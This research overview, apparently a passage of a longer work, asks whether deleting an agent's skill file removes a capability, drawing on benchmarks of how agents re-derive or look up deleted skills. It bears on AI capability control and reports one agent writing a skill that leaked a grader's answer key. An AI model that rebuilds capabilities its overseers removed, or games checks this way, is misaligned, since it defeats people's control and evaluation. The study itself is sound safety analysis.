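# Does deleting an AI agent's skill file remove the capability?

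## What a skill file holds and what deleting it could remove

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps: it reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and decides what to do next. The model cannot do this alone. The software around it, the harness, gives it tools and files and carries out the actions it proposes. Many agents now also have skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The language model that the agent runs on, with no skill loaded, is the base model. (Elsewhere that phrase often means a model before fine-tuning, which is something else.)

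Storing know-how in a folder is appealing because people can open it, correct it, or delete it. But deleting a skill doesn't change the base model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what the model learned. So the agent may still be able to do the job, either because the model never needed the instructions or because it can get them back.

### Inside the folder

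Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described the skill format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard in December of that year. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a short description of what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any form. Optional subfolders hold scripts for the agent to run, longer reference documents, and assets such as templates or lookup tables.

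An agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the text the model receives before any user request. This takes about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. If a skill looks relevant to the task, the agent reads all of SKILL.md into its context window, the text the model can take in at one time. It opens the skill's other files only when it needs them.

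Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents. Claude already knew a lot about understanding PDFs but was limited at manipulating them, for instance at filling in a form. When a user asks for help with a form, Claude runs a command to read the skill's SKILL.md, which mentions a second file on forms, and reads that file too before helping with the form. Claude can also run a Python script in the folder, without reading it, to extract every form field from a PDF.

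If the folder is deleted, then from the next startup the system prompt no longer lists the skill, and Claude has no instructions to read or script to run. Claude still knows what it knew about PDFs before the skill was written. It may well know enough to write its own form-field extractor, which is fairly ordinary programming. In that case, Claude would work somewhat more slowly and less consistently without the skill, but would lose little else.

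How far that example generalizes depends on what a given folder contains. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of when to retire skills, separates the capability that a skill teaches from connecting text and from details that teach nothing, such as the filename of one particular project. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents keep know-how outside the model, divides the expertise itself into procedures, rules of thumb and constraints. Procedures set out the steps, their order and when to stop. Rules of thumb help when a step fails, such as what to try first and when to back off. Constraints are requirements such as which tests must pass or which systems the agent must leave alone. Deleting a constraint, such as an instruction never to touch a live database, removes a restraint on the agent but none of its abilities.

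### The file, the reliability and the ability

Deleting a skill removes a file. The agent may also stop performing the task reliably, or become unable to perform it at all. These three effects are easy to confuse.

Deleting a skill file can make an agent less reliable without removing its ability to do the task. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, a model may be able in principle to do a task but still have to rebuild the workflow on every attempt. The agent might skip a step on one run, and use a tool erratically or stop too early on another. A written procedure reduces that variation, and deleting the procedure brings it back.

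Whether the deletion succeeded depends on why the owner deleted the file. Suppose an agent finished a job nine times in ten with the skill and finishes it four times in ten without it. A company that relied on the agent for that job has lost something valuable. But if the skill described how to break into a computer network, and the owner deleted it to prevent break-ins, the deletion has not achieved its purpose, because an attacker can try again whenever the agent fails.

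### Scores with and without the skill

The usual way to measure what a skill contributes is to run the same agent on the same task with and without the skill. The gain is the score with the skill (the aided score) minus the score without it (the unaided score).

Wang and colleagues define the scores over a list of checks that a grader applies to each run. If the list has $n$ checks, and the agent makes $k$ runs without the skill and passes $P$ checks in all, then the unaided score is

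$$U = \frac{P}{nk}.$$

This is the average share of checks passed. With ten checks and three runs, 24 passes out of 30 give 0.80. The aided score $A$ is the same average over runs with the skill, and the gain is $A - U$. Wang and colleagues count only checks that require information from the skill that a competent engineer could not reliably supply without it. They leave out checks that any decent attempt would pass, such as whether an output file exists, because those would inflate the unaided score.

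A hypothetical agent might have two skill files. One explains how to file expense claims in a company's in-house software, including its unusual codes and order of approvals. The other explains how to turn a spreadsheet into charts.

| Invented skill | Aided score | Unaided score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense claims | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Charts | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

With the skills in place, the agent appears equally good at the expense and chart jobs. If the owner deletes the expense skill, the agent mostly fails at that job, at least at first. Deleting the chart skill barely affects its ability to make charts. That is a good result if the owner was tidying up a crowded library, but a failure if the owner wanted an agent that could not make charts.

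In Wang and colleagues' terms, the chart skill is internalized because the model already knows its content and succeeds without the file. The expense skill works, since the agent does well with it and badly without it. They call a skill uncovered when the agent does badly either way. A skill with an aided score of 0.10 and an unaided score of 0.05 has the same gain as the chart skill, 0.05, but the agent can hardly do the task at all. Since the gain measures only what the file adds while it is there, what remains after a deletion has to be judged by the unaided score.

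### Why a failure without the skill proves little

If an agent succeeds without the skill file on a task that requires the skill's content, it has the ability. Failure doesn't show that the ability is missing, because the model may have had the knowledge but not used it that time, picked a worse approach, or run out of steps.

$U(e)$ is the agent's unaided score under conditions $e$, which cover the wording of the request, the tools, the number of attempts and the time allowed. What the agent can do without the skill is the highest value of $U(e)$ over all the conditions it might meet. A single test measures $U(e)$ under one set of conditions so, leaving aside luck and grading errors, its score is a lower bound on that maximum and may be well below it.

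Repeated attempts alone can greatly raise the chance of success. Suppose the 0.15 for expense claims means a 15% chance of full success per attempt. If attempts are independent and the agent can tell when one has worked, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 0.80, in ten attempts and about 0.96 in twenty. Both assumptions are generous. A model that is missing one approval code will probably fail the same way every time, and an agent that files wrong claims until one goes through does some damage in the process. Still, an agent that scores 0.15 on a single attempt could nearly always succeed eventually.

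Research on testing language models supports the general point. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) cites studies in which different prompting, steering or fine-tuning exposed different fractions of what a model could do. It treats the behavior testers have observed as part of a model's full ability, a part that grows as methods of drawing out ability improve. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examines solutions that do not work through cause and effect, which it treats as something models have learned but do not express under ordinary prompting. When asked for such solutions outright, three models produced them in 80% to 87% of trials. The researchers added those 90 trials after the main study without preregistering a plan, so the percentages are best taken as an illustration.

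A model does not always have the ability without the skill file. Some facts were never in its training data, and no phrasing of the request will produce them. A low score without the file doesn't establish that the ability is missing, and settling the question requires a stronger attempt to elicit it.

### Ways back

Re-derivation means producing a deleted procedure again without a copy of it. The model may do this from what it learned in training, perhaps after some reasoning, or by experimenting and using error messages or test results to see whether each attempt worked. Zhou and colleagues cite Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft and built up a library of skills in code by exploring, watching what its programs did and checking its own results. An agent that can build its own skills may also be able to rebuild a deleted one.

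The other routes bring in information from outside the model. A user may unintentionally supply a hint, such as "use the March codes, not the old ones", which reveals much of a procedure. The agent may also look the procedure up. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists five public platforms for sharing skills, the largest with more than 700,000 entries, so the agent may be able to find a skill that came from a public collection with a single search. A copy may also survive somewhere in the agent's system, for instance in the text of a session that is still running.

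Different measures would block each of these routes. Cutting off the network stops the agent from searching but doesn't affect what the model already knows. Limiting attempts makes it harder for the agent to experiment, but a user can get around the limit by giving the right hint. Saying that a capability was "removed" is therefore incomplete without stating the model, the harness, whether the agent has network access, how many attempts it gets, and how much help it receives.

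Evaluation researchers already ask for this kind of statement. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list several things to specify, including how testers access the model, its settings, any auxiliary tools and the budget for running it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI, goes further and argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a test configuration unless it explains how the testers drew the ability out. It also cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that, on certain agent tasks, such differences in method mattered much more than differences between versions of a model. A claim that an ability is gone needs at least as much detail, because it rests on failed tests.

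### Two starting views

Some safety researchers want agents that keep learning after release to do so in text, so that people can see what they have learned. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence of posts, counts SKILL.md files as an early form of such learning. It recommends designs that people can interpret and easily control, with safety-critical updates made in text instead of in the weights. Memories in plain language also give overseers something more to monitor. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, similarly recommended that users be able to interpret an agent's memories of its own past, add to them, delete them and detach them from the rest of the system, and that the agent not be able to edit them.

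Knowledge in a model's weights is harder to remove than a skill file. Deleting the file leaves the weights unchanged, whereas machine unlearning changes them so that the model behaves as if it had never learned certain material. Unlearning is known to be vulnerable to relearning attacks, in which a small amount of further training brings back knowledge the model seemed to have lost. DeChant judged in January 2025 that methods for deleting information from weights were not yet reliable.

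These researchers don't promise that deleting a skill file removes the ability. DeChant thinks an agent's own history is the easiest information to keep from it, because that history is not widely available, and warns that publicly available skills will be hard to withhold from any agent with internet access. The sequence on continual learning raises a different concern, that agents restricted to text might lose out to competitors. It describes a strong case that some kinds of learning need changes to the weights, because language models are bad at handling a lot of interrelated complexity in their context window.

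Zhou, Chai and colleagues argue in their externalization review that a skill mainly changes an agent's task "from inventing a workflow to selecting and following one", rather than expanding the set of actions open to it. They borrow a comparison from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, in which a shopping list turns a problem of recall into one of recognition without enlarging anyone's memory. Someone who loses the list can still shop, but will probably forget something. If skills work the same way, much of the ability was already in the model.

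This is an interpretation, and the review presents its reading of skills as primarily theoretical. Anthropic's own descriptions differ. The post on the PDF skill describes giving Claude new abilities, while *Building agents with Skills* (2026) describes agents that already have intelligence and capabilities but not always the expertise for real work. The review also allows for skills that are nothing like a shopping list. It argues that stable, general competence belongs in the model's weights, and that fast-changing information, such as the details of a software interface or the structure of an organization, belongs outside them. It also predicts that this division will change as better models make some outside support redundant. On this account, deleting the chart skill should make the agent a little less consistent, while deleting the expense skill should also remove the ability to do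 the task until the agent finds the codes somewhere else.

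## Can a model write the missing skill itself?

The simplest way for an agent to recover a deleted skill is to recreate it. The agent may work out the procedure during the task, in which case its score without the skill shows how often it succeeds, or it may write the instructions first and then follow them. SkillsBench, a benchmark that measures how much skills help, covers both methods.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, most of which would take a human specialist more than an hour. Contributors supplied skills written independently of the benchmark, and reviewers rejected any skill that gave away the answer to a particular task. Each run started in a fresh container, an isolated copy of a computer system that held the task's data. A script then checked the output, and the run passed only if every check succeeded. The study covered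 18 pairings of a model with a harness. Each pairing attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

### What survives without the files

The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them, so agents without the files reached about two thirds of the pass rate they had with them. This share varied by model. In the open-source harness OpenHands, it was about half for MiniMax M2.7 and about 85% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

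The average includes some tasks that agents never passed without the skill. On an intrusion-detection task, none of the 54 runs without the skill passed, whereas 81.5% passed with it. The ten most helpful skills raised pass rates by 67 percentage points on average. On 13 other tasks, the skills lowered the pass rate, in some cases because they prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed.

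The benefit of skills also varies by field. Without them, agents succeeded about equally often in natural science (42.0%) and mathematics (45.7%). Skills added 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics. Deleting the skills would therefore eliminate about 40% of the agents' successes in natural science and less than 20% in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that training data covers some fields well but includes much less about specialized workflows, such as scientific signal processing. The comparison is rough because there were only 14 tasks in one field and eight in the other.

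The two-thirds figure may not hold for skills in general. Reviewers dropped tasks where the skills made no measurable difference, and they picked skills well above average in quality. An ordinary skill probably adds less, so deleting it probably removes less capability. But the benchmark's rules also favor general expertise over private details. An agent would presumably keep much less of the capability after losing a skill full of one company's approval codes, like the one in the expense-claims example.

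### Writing the skill before trying the task

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write their own skills to replace the experts' skills. They used three harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, each running a model from its own developer. Each test had two sessions.

In the first session, an agent receives the task and its files. Its only skill is Anthropic's skill-creator, a guide to writing skills. Its instructions are to look around only as far as it needs to understand the workflow, without solving the task, and then to write one or more skill folders for another agent facing this type of task, with scripts if they would help. In the second session, a fresh agent attempts the task with those folders in place of the experts' skills. It sees none of the first agent's reasoning.

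| Harness and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Expert skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three pairings did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills. A few of the runs with self-written skills are missing, but even if all of them had passed, they would have added about 3 points at most. The Claude Code agents also ran at a higher effort setting with self-written skills than without skills, which should have helped them if it made any difference.

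In February 2026, an earlier version of *SkillsBench* (2026) reported no average benefit from self-written skills. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026), a study of agents in offensive cybersecurity, gives that earlier effect as a loss of 1.3 points. The tasks and models changed between versions, so the larger loss in the current version doesn't mean that models have become worse at writing skills.

### Why the self-written skills did harm

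*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), which compares expert and self-written skills item by item, correctly cites the SkillsBench result as a sign that agents' own skills do not reproduce the gain from expert ones. This could be because models cannot re-derive the skills, but missing knowledge alone can't explain a score below the unaided one. A skill that contained only what the model already knew should leave the score roughly unchanged. Claude Code scored 8 points lower with its own skills than without any, so something about writing or using the files lowered its score.

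Li and colleagues looked for the cause by reading 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, most of which they chose because the scores with and without the various skills differed widely. In 10 of the 12, the agent never opened or mentioned the self-written skills, so what the skills contained had no effect on whether those runs passed or failed.

The audit doesn't explain why both pairings scored more than 11 points below their unaided scores, since a file that an agent never opens should make no difference. Agents may have opened the skills more often in the unaudited runs. The evidence for Gemini CLI is also indirect, because its logs omit what the tools returned.

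In Claude Code, the two sessions shared a single run, and writing the skill could use up the effort meant for the task. One task asked for a 3D model in a different file format. The first agent converted the model correctly and checked the result, but saved the file only in a temporary folder because it had been instructed not to solve the task. The log ends while the agent is still writing the skill. The run counts as a failure, although Claude Code passes the same task both with the expert's skill and with no skill.

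Other failures do look like missing knowledge. For a task called 3d-scan-calc, which asks for the mass of a scanned object, the self-written skill stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimeters, and its script converted them accordingly. In both runs the second agent used the script without questioning it and got a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand, though every other step was correct. The expert's skill warns against this assumption. However, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checker ten days later to accept the millimeter reading as well, which weakens this example. A task on measuring vital signs by radar is better evidence, because the self-written skill left out a cross-check that the expert had included, and its own limits were too loose to catch an implausible result.

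A self-written skill succeeded most clearly on a task about an unstable web page. Claude Code passed with its own skill and failed with the expert's. The first agent had written the skill inside the sandbox where the task was graded. Its file named the faulty components, listed every page element that the checker would inspect and gave the order of the fixes. Li and colleagues call this leakage, since the file is an answer key for one page and not a reusable procedure. That is the right verdict for a benchmark of reusable skills, but the agent could still have repaired that page after an owner deleted the expert's skill to prevent it.

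Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not separate the quality of the skills from problems in finding and using them. It does show that, at least in this setup, instructions written in advance and never tried out are a poor substitute for an expert's.

Model-written skills did better in one experiment in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), often beating handcrafted ones. The experiment called each model once per task and supplied the skill with the instructions, so writing the skill could not take resources away from the task. The result may be partly because handcrafted skills are sometimes not very good. In *SkillEvolBench* (2026), curated skills that agents could not revise did worse on average than no skill.

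### Writing the skill after practice

In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that wrote skills from their own attempts at a task. They ran several harnesses, including their own, also called MUSE-Autoskill, on 75 SkillsBench tasks, all with GPT-5.5. The agent first attempted each task without skills. If an attempt produced a usable run, the agent condensed it into a skill. MUSE-Autoskill also checked each new skill and repaired it when a check failed. The agent then attempted the same task five more times with the skill it had written.

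MUSE-Autoskill produced skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. On those 47, its average reward (the checker's score for a run, which can include partial credit) was 74.9% with no skill, 81.2% with human-written skills and 85.2% with its own. Judging by these averages alone, it seems that an owner could delete the human-written skills and the agent would soon do better than before.

But the agent could write a skill only after a good run, so the 47 tasks are a favorable sample. We can calculate the results for the other 28 from the averages that Lin and colleagues report for all 75 tasks.

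| Tasks | No skill | Human skill | Own skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 with a self-written skill | 74.9% | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| 28 without one | about 0% | about 24% | none to test |
| All 75 | 47.0% | 59.7% | 53.4% |

On the 28 remaining tasks, the agent scored essentially nothing unaided. The human skills mattered most on these tasks because they allowed the agent some success, and practice produced nothing to replace them. If someone deleted the human skills, the agent would keep its ability on the 47 tasks and lose whatever it had on the 28.

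Over all 75 tasks, human skills added 12.7 points and MUSE-Autoskill's own skills added 6.5, about half as much. (Lin and colleagues count the 28 tasks as zeros in the second figure, which doesn't reduce the agent's gain because its unaided score on them was also zero.) By the same calculation, Codex's own skills added about a fifth as much as human skills, and Claude Code's added about an eighth. All three agents ran on the same model, so how much of the human-skill gain an agent recovers depends heavily on the harness.

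Testing each skill on the task that produced it also inflates the results, as Lin and colleagues point out. They inspected the 50 skill folders that MUSE-Autoskill wrote and found no stored answers, but some contained file names, paths or numerical ranges from the original run. On SkillLearnBench, a separate benchmark with 100 task instances, MUSE-Autoskill scored 43% without skills, 48% with its own skills and 72% with human-written ones. Its own skills therefore raised the score by only 5 points, compared with 29 for the human-written ones.

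Practice was good at making an occasional success dependable. One task called for a data-processing program that followed a particular project's conventions, which the agent could rarely work out from the documentation in the time it had. It succeeded in one run out of five without a skill, and in all five with a skill distilled from a successful run. If an agent sometimes succeeds at a task and can retry, it will probably succeed at least once, and saving what it learned from that run may be enough to make it reliable. This kind of practice can't begin if the agent has no chance of succeeding, because there is no successful run to learn from.

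A skill written from a lucky run can also make later results worse. On a heating-control task, MUSE-Autoskill's reward fell from 80% without a skill to 20% with one it had written itself. The skill recorded a way of tuning the controller that suited the noise in the original run but often failed in later ones.

### Recall and rediscovery

The SkillsBench agents had to write a procedure from memory, without trying it out. The MUSE-Autoskill agents could rediscover one by acting, seeing what happened and keeping what worked. Both are ways to re-derive a skill, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

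*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches within one setup. It used 200 spreadsheet tasks for practice and another 200 for the test, so a skill could not succeed by storing details of the test tasks. It put the skill's main text directly into the prompt so that the agent could not overlook it.

The model, Qwen3.5-122B, first wrote a spreadsheet skill from memory, then attempted the 200 practice tasks with that draft. For each failed run, a second copy of the model acted as an analyst. It opened the files, compared the agent's answer with the correct one, proposed a cause and tested a fix. Ni and colleagues discarded the case if the analyst couldn't establish why the run had failed. Finally, the model merged the proposed edits into one skill, giving priority to those that recurred across many runs. Nobody changed the model's weights.

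Ni and colleagues also tried a simpler analyst that read only the log of each failed run and proposed an edit in one step. The table shows pass rates on the 200 test tasks and on WikiTableQuestions, a set of table questions that the agent had not practiced on.

| Skill | Spreadsheet tasks | Table questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 21.5% |
| Written from memory | 26.2% | 23.7% |
| From failed runs, logs only | 27.2% | 47.3% |
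| From failed runs, checked against answers | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Human-written | 48.3% | 74.7% |

On the spreadsheet tasks, the skill written from memory was no better than having no skill, while the one written from checked failures matched the human-written skill. This is stronger evidence about recall than the SkillsBench result, because neither an unopened file nor a displaced task can explain it. However, on a larger set of spreadsheet problems that gave credit for partial solutions, the skill written from memory raised the score from 28.9% to 36.6%, level with the human-written skill.

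Practice runs alone did not close the gap on the spreadsheet tasks, where the skill written by the analyst that saw only logs gave no benefit. Ni and colleagues compared the two analysts on 33 failures and found that they clearly disagreed on 18. When a parsing error message appeared in the log, the log-only analyst named it as the cause in 57% of cases, against 14% for the analyst that could check. In one run, the log-only analyst listed three nonexistent causes of failure for an output that was correct. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, did no better without the checking procedure. Given the runs labeled as successes or failures and asked to write a skill with skill-creator, it produced one that scored 26.7%.

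The correct answers may not fully explain the better analyst's results, since it could also open files and work through several steps. On the table questions, its skill did worse than the log-only skill, and the human-written skill was far ahead of both. So the agent regained the procedure for the kind of task it had practiced, but not the broader usefulness of the human-written skill. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, regained less from its own practice, rising from 20.2% with the draft from memory to 24.0%.

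*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, suggests that modest gains are typical. The researchers had five models distill skills from the practice runs of six models in five domains, including household tasks in a simulated environment, software repair and web search. They then tested each skill on new tasks. About 75% of the combinations scored higher than the model did without a skill, and about 25% scored lower. The study did not compare these skills with expert ones, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of a deleted expert skill a model could recover through practice.

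They did vary the mix of successes and failures in the practice runs, and skills distilled from failures alone were consistently the worst. But when Ni and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B start from its own draft, failures alone produced a better skill for the spreadsheet tasks than successes alone or a mix of the two. The results probably differ because Ni and colleagues' analyst of failures had the correct answers. A failed run shows that something went wrong, but a model also needs a success, a correct answer or a test to learn what would have been right.

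Huang and colleagues also found that a skill's text is a poor guide to its value. They showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would help more. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, which is about chance, and only 15.8% of the time when the two differed by 5 points or more. Its accuracy rose to 73.8% with a checklist derived from earlier results. The checklist covered whether a skill explained how failures happen, gave specific actions and named risky actions to avoid. An agent tends to learn these things by trying the task. Asking a model to write out a deleted procedure and judging whether the result sounds competent is therefore a weak test of whether the ability is gone.

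Feedback can also make a written skill unnecessary. *When Skills Don't Help* found that skills distilled from past runs raised success in offensive cybersecurity by 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Its explanation is that such a skill is a lossy summary of feedback the environment provides anyway. If that is right, an agent that can test a system and see how it responds may rediscover the procedure during the task, and deleting the file would remove little of the capability.

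A model can recall a skill from its weights alone. To rediscover one, it also needs attempts and some way to tell a good result from a bad one, and the rediscovered skill lasts only if the agent can save what it has learned. An owner can limit all of these, but doing so often makes the agent worse at its legitimate work.

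## Which parts of an expert's skill the model cannot supply

An expert's skill usually mixes general advice that a model could have written itself with details that it would not have included. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* tells authors to assume that Claude is already very smart and to add only context that it lacks. Deleting a skill written that way would mostly remove information that the model could not supply from memory. Real skills also include more general advice, so we need a way to sort their contents to predict what the model would lose.

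In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues studied what happens to an expert's skill when a model keeps rewriting it. To explain their results, they developed a way to measure which parts the model would have written anyway.

### Ten skills from one sentence

A model's prior for a skill is what it would write about the skill's topic without seeing the expert's text. Guo and colleagues estimated this prior for six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They gave each model a one-sentence topic and a target length and had it write ten skills.

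They then split each expert skill into items, such as headings, list entries, paragraphs and code blocks. The 87 skills they took from SkillsBench contain 6,605 items. A judge, which was GPT-5.6-Luna again, compared every item with each of the ten self-written skills and decided whether the skill stated the same content. Mentioning the same filename or number was not enough. Each item gets a count

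$$c = \sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th self-written skill states the item and 0 if it doesn't. An item with a count of 0 is outside the model's prior. An item with a count of 1 or more can be called a shared item, since the expert and the model both wrote it.

Suppose an expense-claims skill says to check the total before submitting and to use the code 7714 for travel booked through one particular office. If a model wrote ten versions of this skill without seeing the original, it would probably include the advice about the total in most of them and the code in none.

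Roughly half of the items that experts wrote for SkillsBench were outside a given model's prior, meaning the model included them in none of its ten self-written skills. The share ranged from 42% to 52% across the six models. It was 42% for GPT-5.6-Luna, which included 19% of the items in all ten.

The models also tended to miss the same things. An item outside one model's prior was outside another's 82% of the time, compared with 48% if their gaps were unrelated, and 1,866 items (28%) were outside the prior of all six. If an owner deletes a skill and later switches to another of these models, the new one is unlikely to fill many of the gaps.

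### Thirty rounds of rewriting

In the main experiment, each model received an expert skill, its topic, and an instruction to identify problems and improve the skill. It had no task to try the skill on and no feedback. Each rewrite became the input for the next, for thirty rounds. The same model then used the rewritten skills. On SkillsBench, it worked as an agent with one skill per task. The rewriting changed only the main document, not any scripts.

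Guo and colleagues also used two sets of questions that a model answers in a single step with the skill in its prompt. LogicBench has 760 questions on logical reasoning, and MedCalc-Bench has 1,100 that require a medical calculation based on a patient's notes.

Performance fell on all three benchmarks. The average pass rate on SkillsBench dropped from 40.2% with the original skills to 25.7% after thirty rounds of rewriting. About half of the loss came with the first rewrite, although MiMo-V2.5-Pro briefly improved. By the end, every agent had lost at least 10 points. On LogicBench, average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, no better than without a skill. On MedCalc-Bench, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% that the models reached without a skill.

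A rewritten skill can be worse than none because an altered instruction may mislead the model, so the losses from rewriting don't estimate the effect of deletion. The scores without a skill are a better guide. They imply that deleting the whole skill would lower accuracy by about 15 points on LogicBench and 9 on MedCalc-Bench, and that the models would still answer 71% and 81% of the questions correctly. Guo and colleagues did not run SkillsBench without skills.

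Averaged over the models and benchmarks, 23.1% of the items outside the prior survived thirty rounds of rewriting, compared with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten self-written skills. On SkillsBench, list entries, paragraphs, code blocks and headings all showed the same pattern, so a tendency to cut certain formats, such as long lists or code, does not explain the difference.

Guo and colleagues argue that a model rewriting a skill without feedback can draw only on the existing text and its own ideas about the topic, so the skill drifts toward what the model would have written from scratch. To test this, they compared the vocabulary of each skill with that of skills the model wrote itself. On a scale where 1 is the typical distance between two self-written skills, the expert originals averaged 1.37. The rewritten skills averaged 1.19 after five rounds and stayed close to that. But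 pass rates kept falling after the fifth round, so this overall similarity in vocabulary is a poor guide to how much useful content a skill still has.

A change of format probably did not cause the lower scores. Huang and colleagues rewrote the same skill as an ordered list, an unordered list, a checklist and ordinary prose, and found no significant difference in how much it helped.

After thirty rounds of rewriting, 30% of the shared SkillsBench items that a model had lost in its first rewrite were present again, compared with only 6% of the lost items outside the prior. The model could see the rest of the skill in each of the 29 later rounds, but that text alone rarely led it to restore the missing detail. Nobody asked it to reconstruct the original, so a direct request might have done better.

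Repeated attempts made up for some of the loss. GPT-5.6-Luna ran every SkillsBench task at least sixteen times with each version of the skill. It passed 39.9% of single attempts with the original skills and 26.7% with the rewritten skills from round thirty. If a task counts as solved when at least one of sixteen attempts passes, the figures rise to 75.3% and 63.2%, so the agent solved many more tasks in sixteen attempts with the rewritten skills than in one attempt with the originals. However, it solved 14 of the 87 tasks at least once with the original skill and never with the rewritten one, while the reverse was true of only two tasks. The agent might have solved some of those 14 with more attempts.

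### Putting the lost items back

Pass rates fell as items outside the prior disappeared, but this doesn't prove that losing them caused the decline. Thirty rounds of rewriting also add text, introduce mistakes and change the order of the instructions. To separate these effects, Guo and colleagues put lost items back and tested the agents again.

They started from the skills after thirty rounds and removed any weakened or altered versions of lost items, so that these wouldn't contradict the originals. They then built three versions from this base. The first restored the lost items outside the prior, the second restored the lost shared items, and the third restored all the lost items. The versions differ only in what was restored, so any difference between their scores must come from the restored items or from chance.

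| Average score | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original skill | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Shared items restored | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Items outside the prior restored | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| All lost items restored | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, restoring the items outside the prior recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points. Restoring the shared items recovered 4.4, and restoring everything recovered 10.2. This is good evidence that losing the items outside the prior caused much of the decline. Whether it caused all of the decline is less clear, because the score stayed more than 4 points below the original even with every lost item restored.

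Restoring the items outside the prior produced twice the recovery of restoring the shared items, but it also put back about 1.8 times as many items, because the models had lost more of them to begin with. From the loss rates that Guo and colleagues report, an average model got back about 2,550 items outside the prior across the 87 skills, compared with about 1,430 shared items. The difference in recovery therefore doesn't show that an item outside the prior is worth twice as much as a shared one.

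Restoring both groups adds 10.2 points, so we can calculate what each group adds when the other is already in place. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) values each part of a skill by adding the parts in different orders and averaging how much the score rises when that part goes in. Two groups can be added in two orders. Items outside the prior add 8.8 points if they go in first and $10.2 - 4.4 = 5.8$ if they go in second, an average of 7.3. Shared items add 4.4 or $10.2 - 8.8 = 1.4$, an average of 2.9. Per item, those outside the prior add only about 1.4 times as much as shared ones, so most of the difference between the groups comes from there being more items outside the prior.

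The contrast was much sharper for a company's own rules. Guo and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer requests under an airline's or retailer's written policy. After thirty rewrites of the policies, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%. Restoring the lost rules outside the prior raised it to 48.2%, while restoring those shared with the prior left it at 23.2%. GPT-6.1-Sol's pass rate fell from 72.6% to 18.9%, even though 66% of the items outside its prior survived. A few missing or altered rules in a policy can evidently make an agent fail most of its tasks. An owner who deletes a skill like the expense-claims one should expect this kind of loss.

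### Taking items out of an intact skill

An appendix to the study reports the reverse test, which is closer to an actual deletion. Guo and colleagues deleted a little under a quarter of the text from the original SkillsBench skills, without rewriting anything. In one version they deleted only items outside the prior, and in the other only shared items. This time they removed the same number of words from both.

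| Change in pass rate | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6.1-Sol | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items outside the prior deleted | −5.7 points | −3.4 points | −4.6 points |
| Shared items deleted | +2.3 points | −1.1 points | +0.6 points |

This result agrees in direction with the restoration test, and the equal word counts remove that test's main weakness. But this test was small, with two models and one run per task, so the average difference of 5.2 points amounts to about nine runs out of 174. When GPT-5.6-Luna repeated the benchmark sixteen times with the same original skills, its pass rate had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so two evaluations of an unchanged skill will often differ by 5 points. This test supports the restoration result but would not be convincing alone.

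Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, gives another reason to think that deleting what a model would have written anyway does little to reduce performance. Nine model configurations passed 68.3% of data-science tasks with no skill, 67.5% with a skill written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 66.9% with an equally long skill about office supplies. But Huang did not test expert skills, and even those might not have helped much on these tasks.

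*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about real deletions. The researchers collected the revision histories of 3,159 public skills for coding agents and looked for rules that name a specific command, path or identifier, such as an instruction to run a certain checking program. For each rule, they wrote a request that called for it, then compared the answers models gave using the skill before the revision with those they gave using the skill after it.

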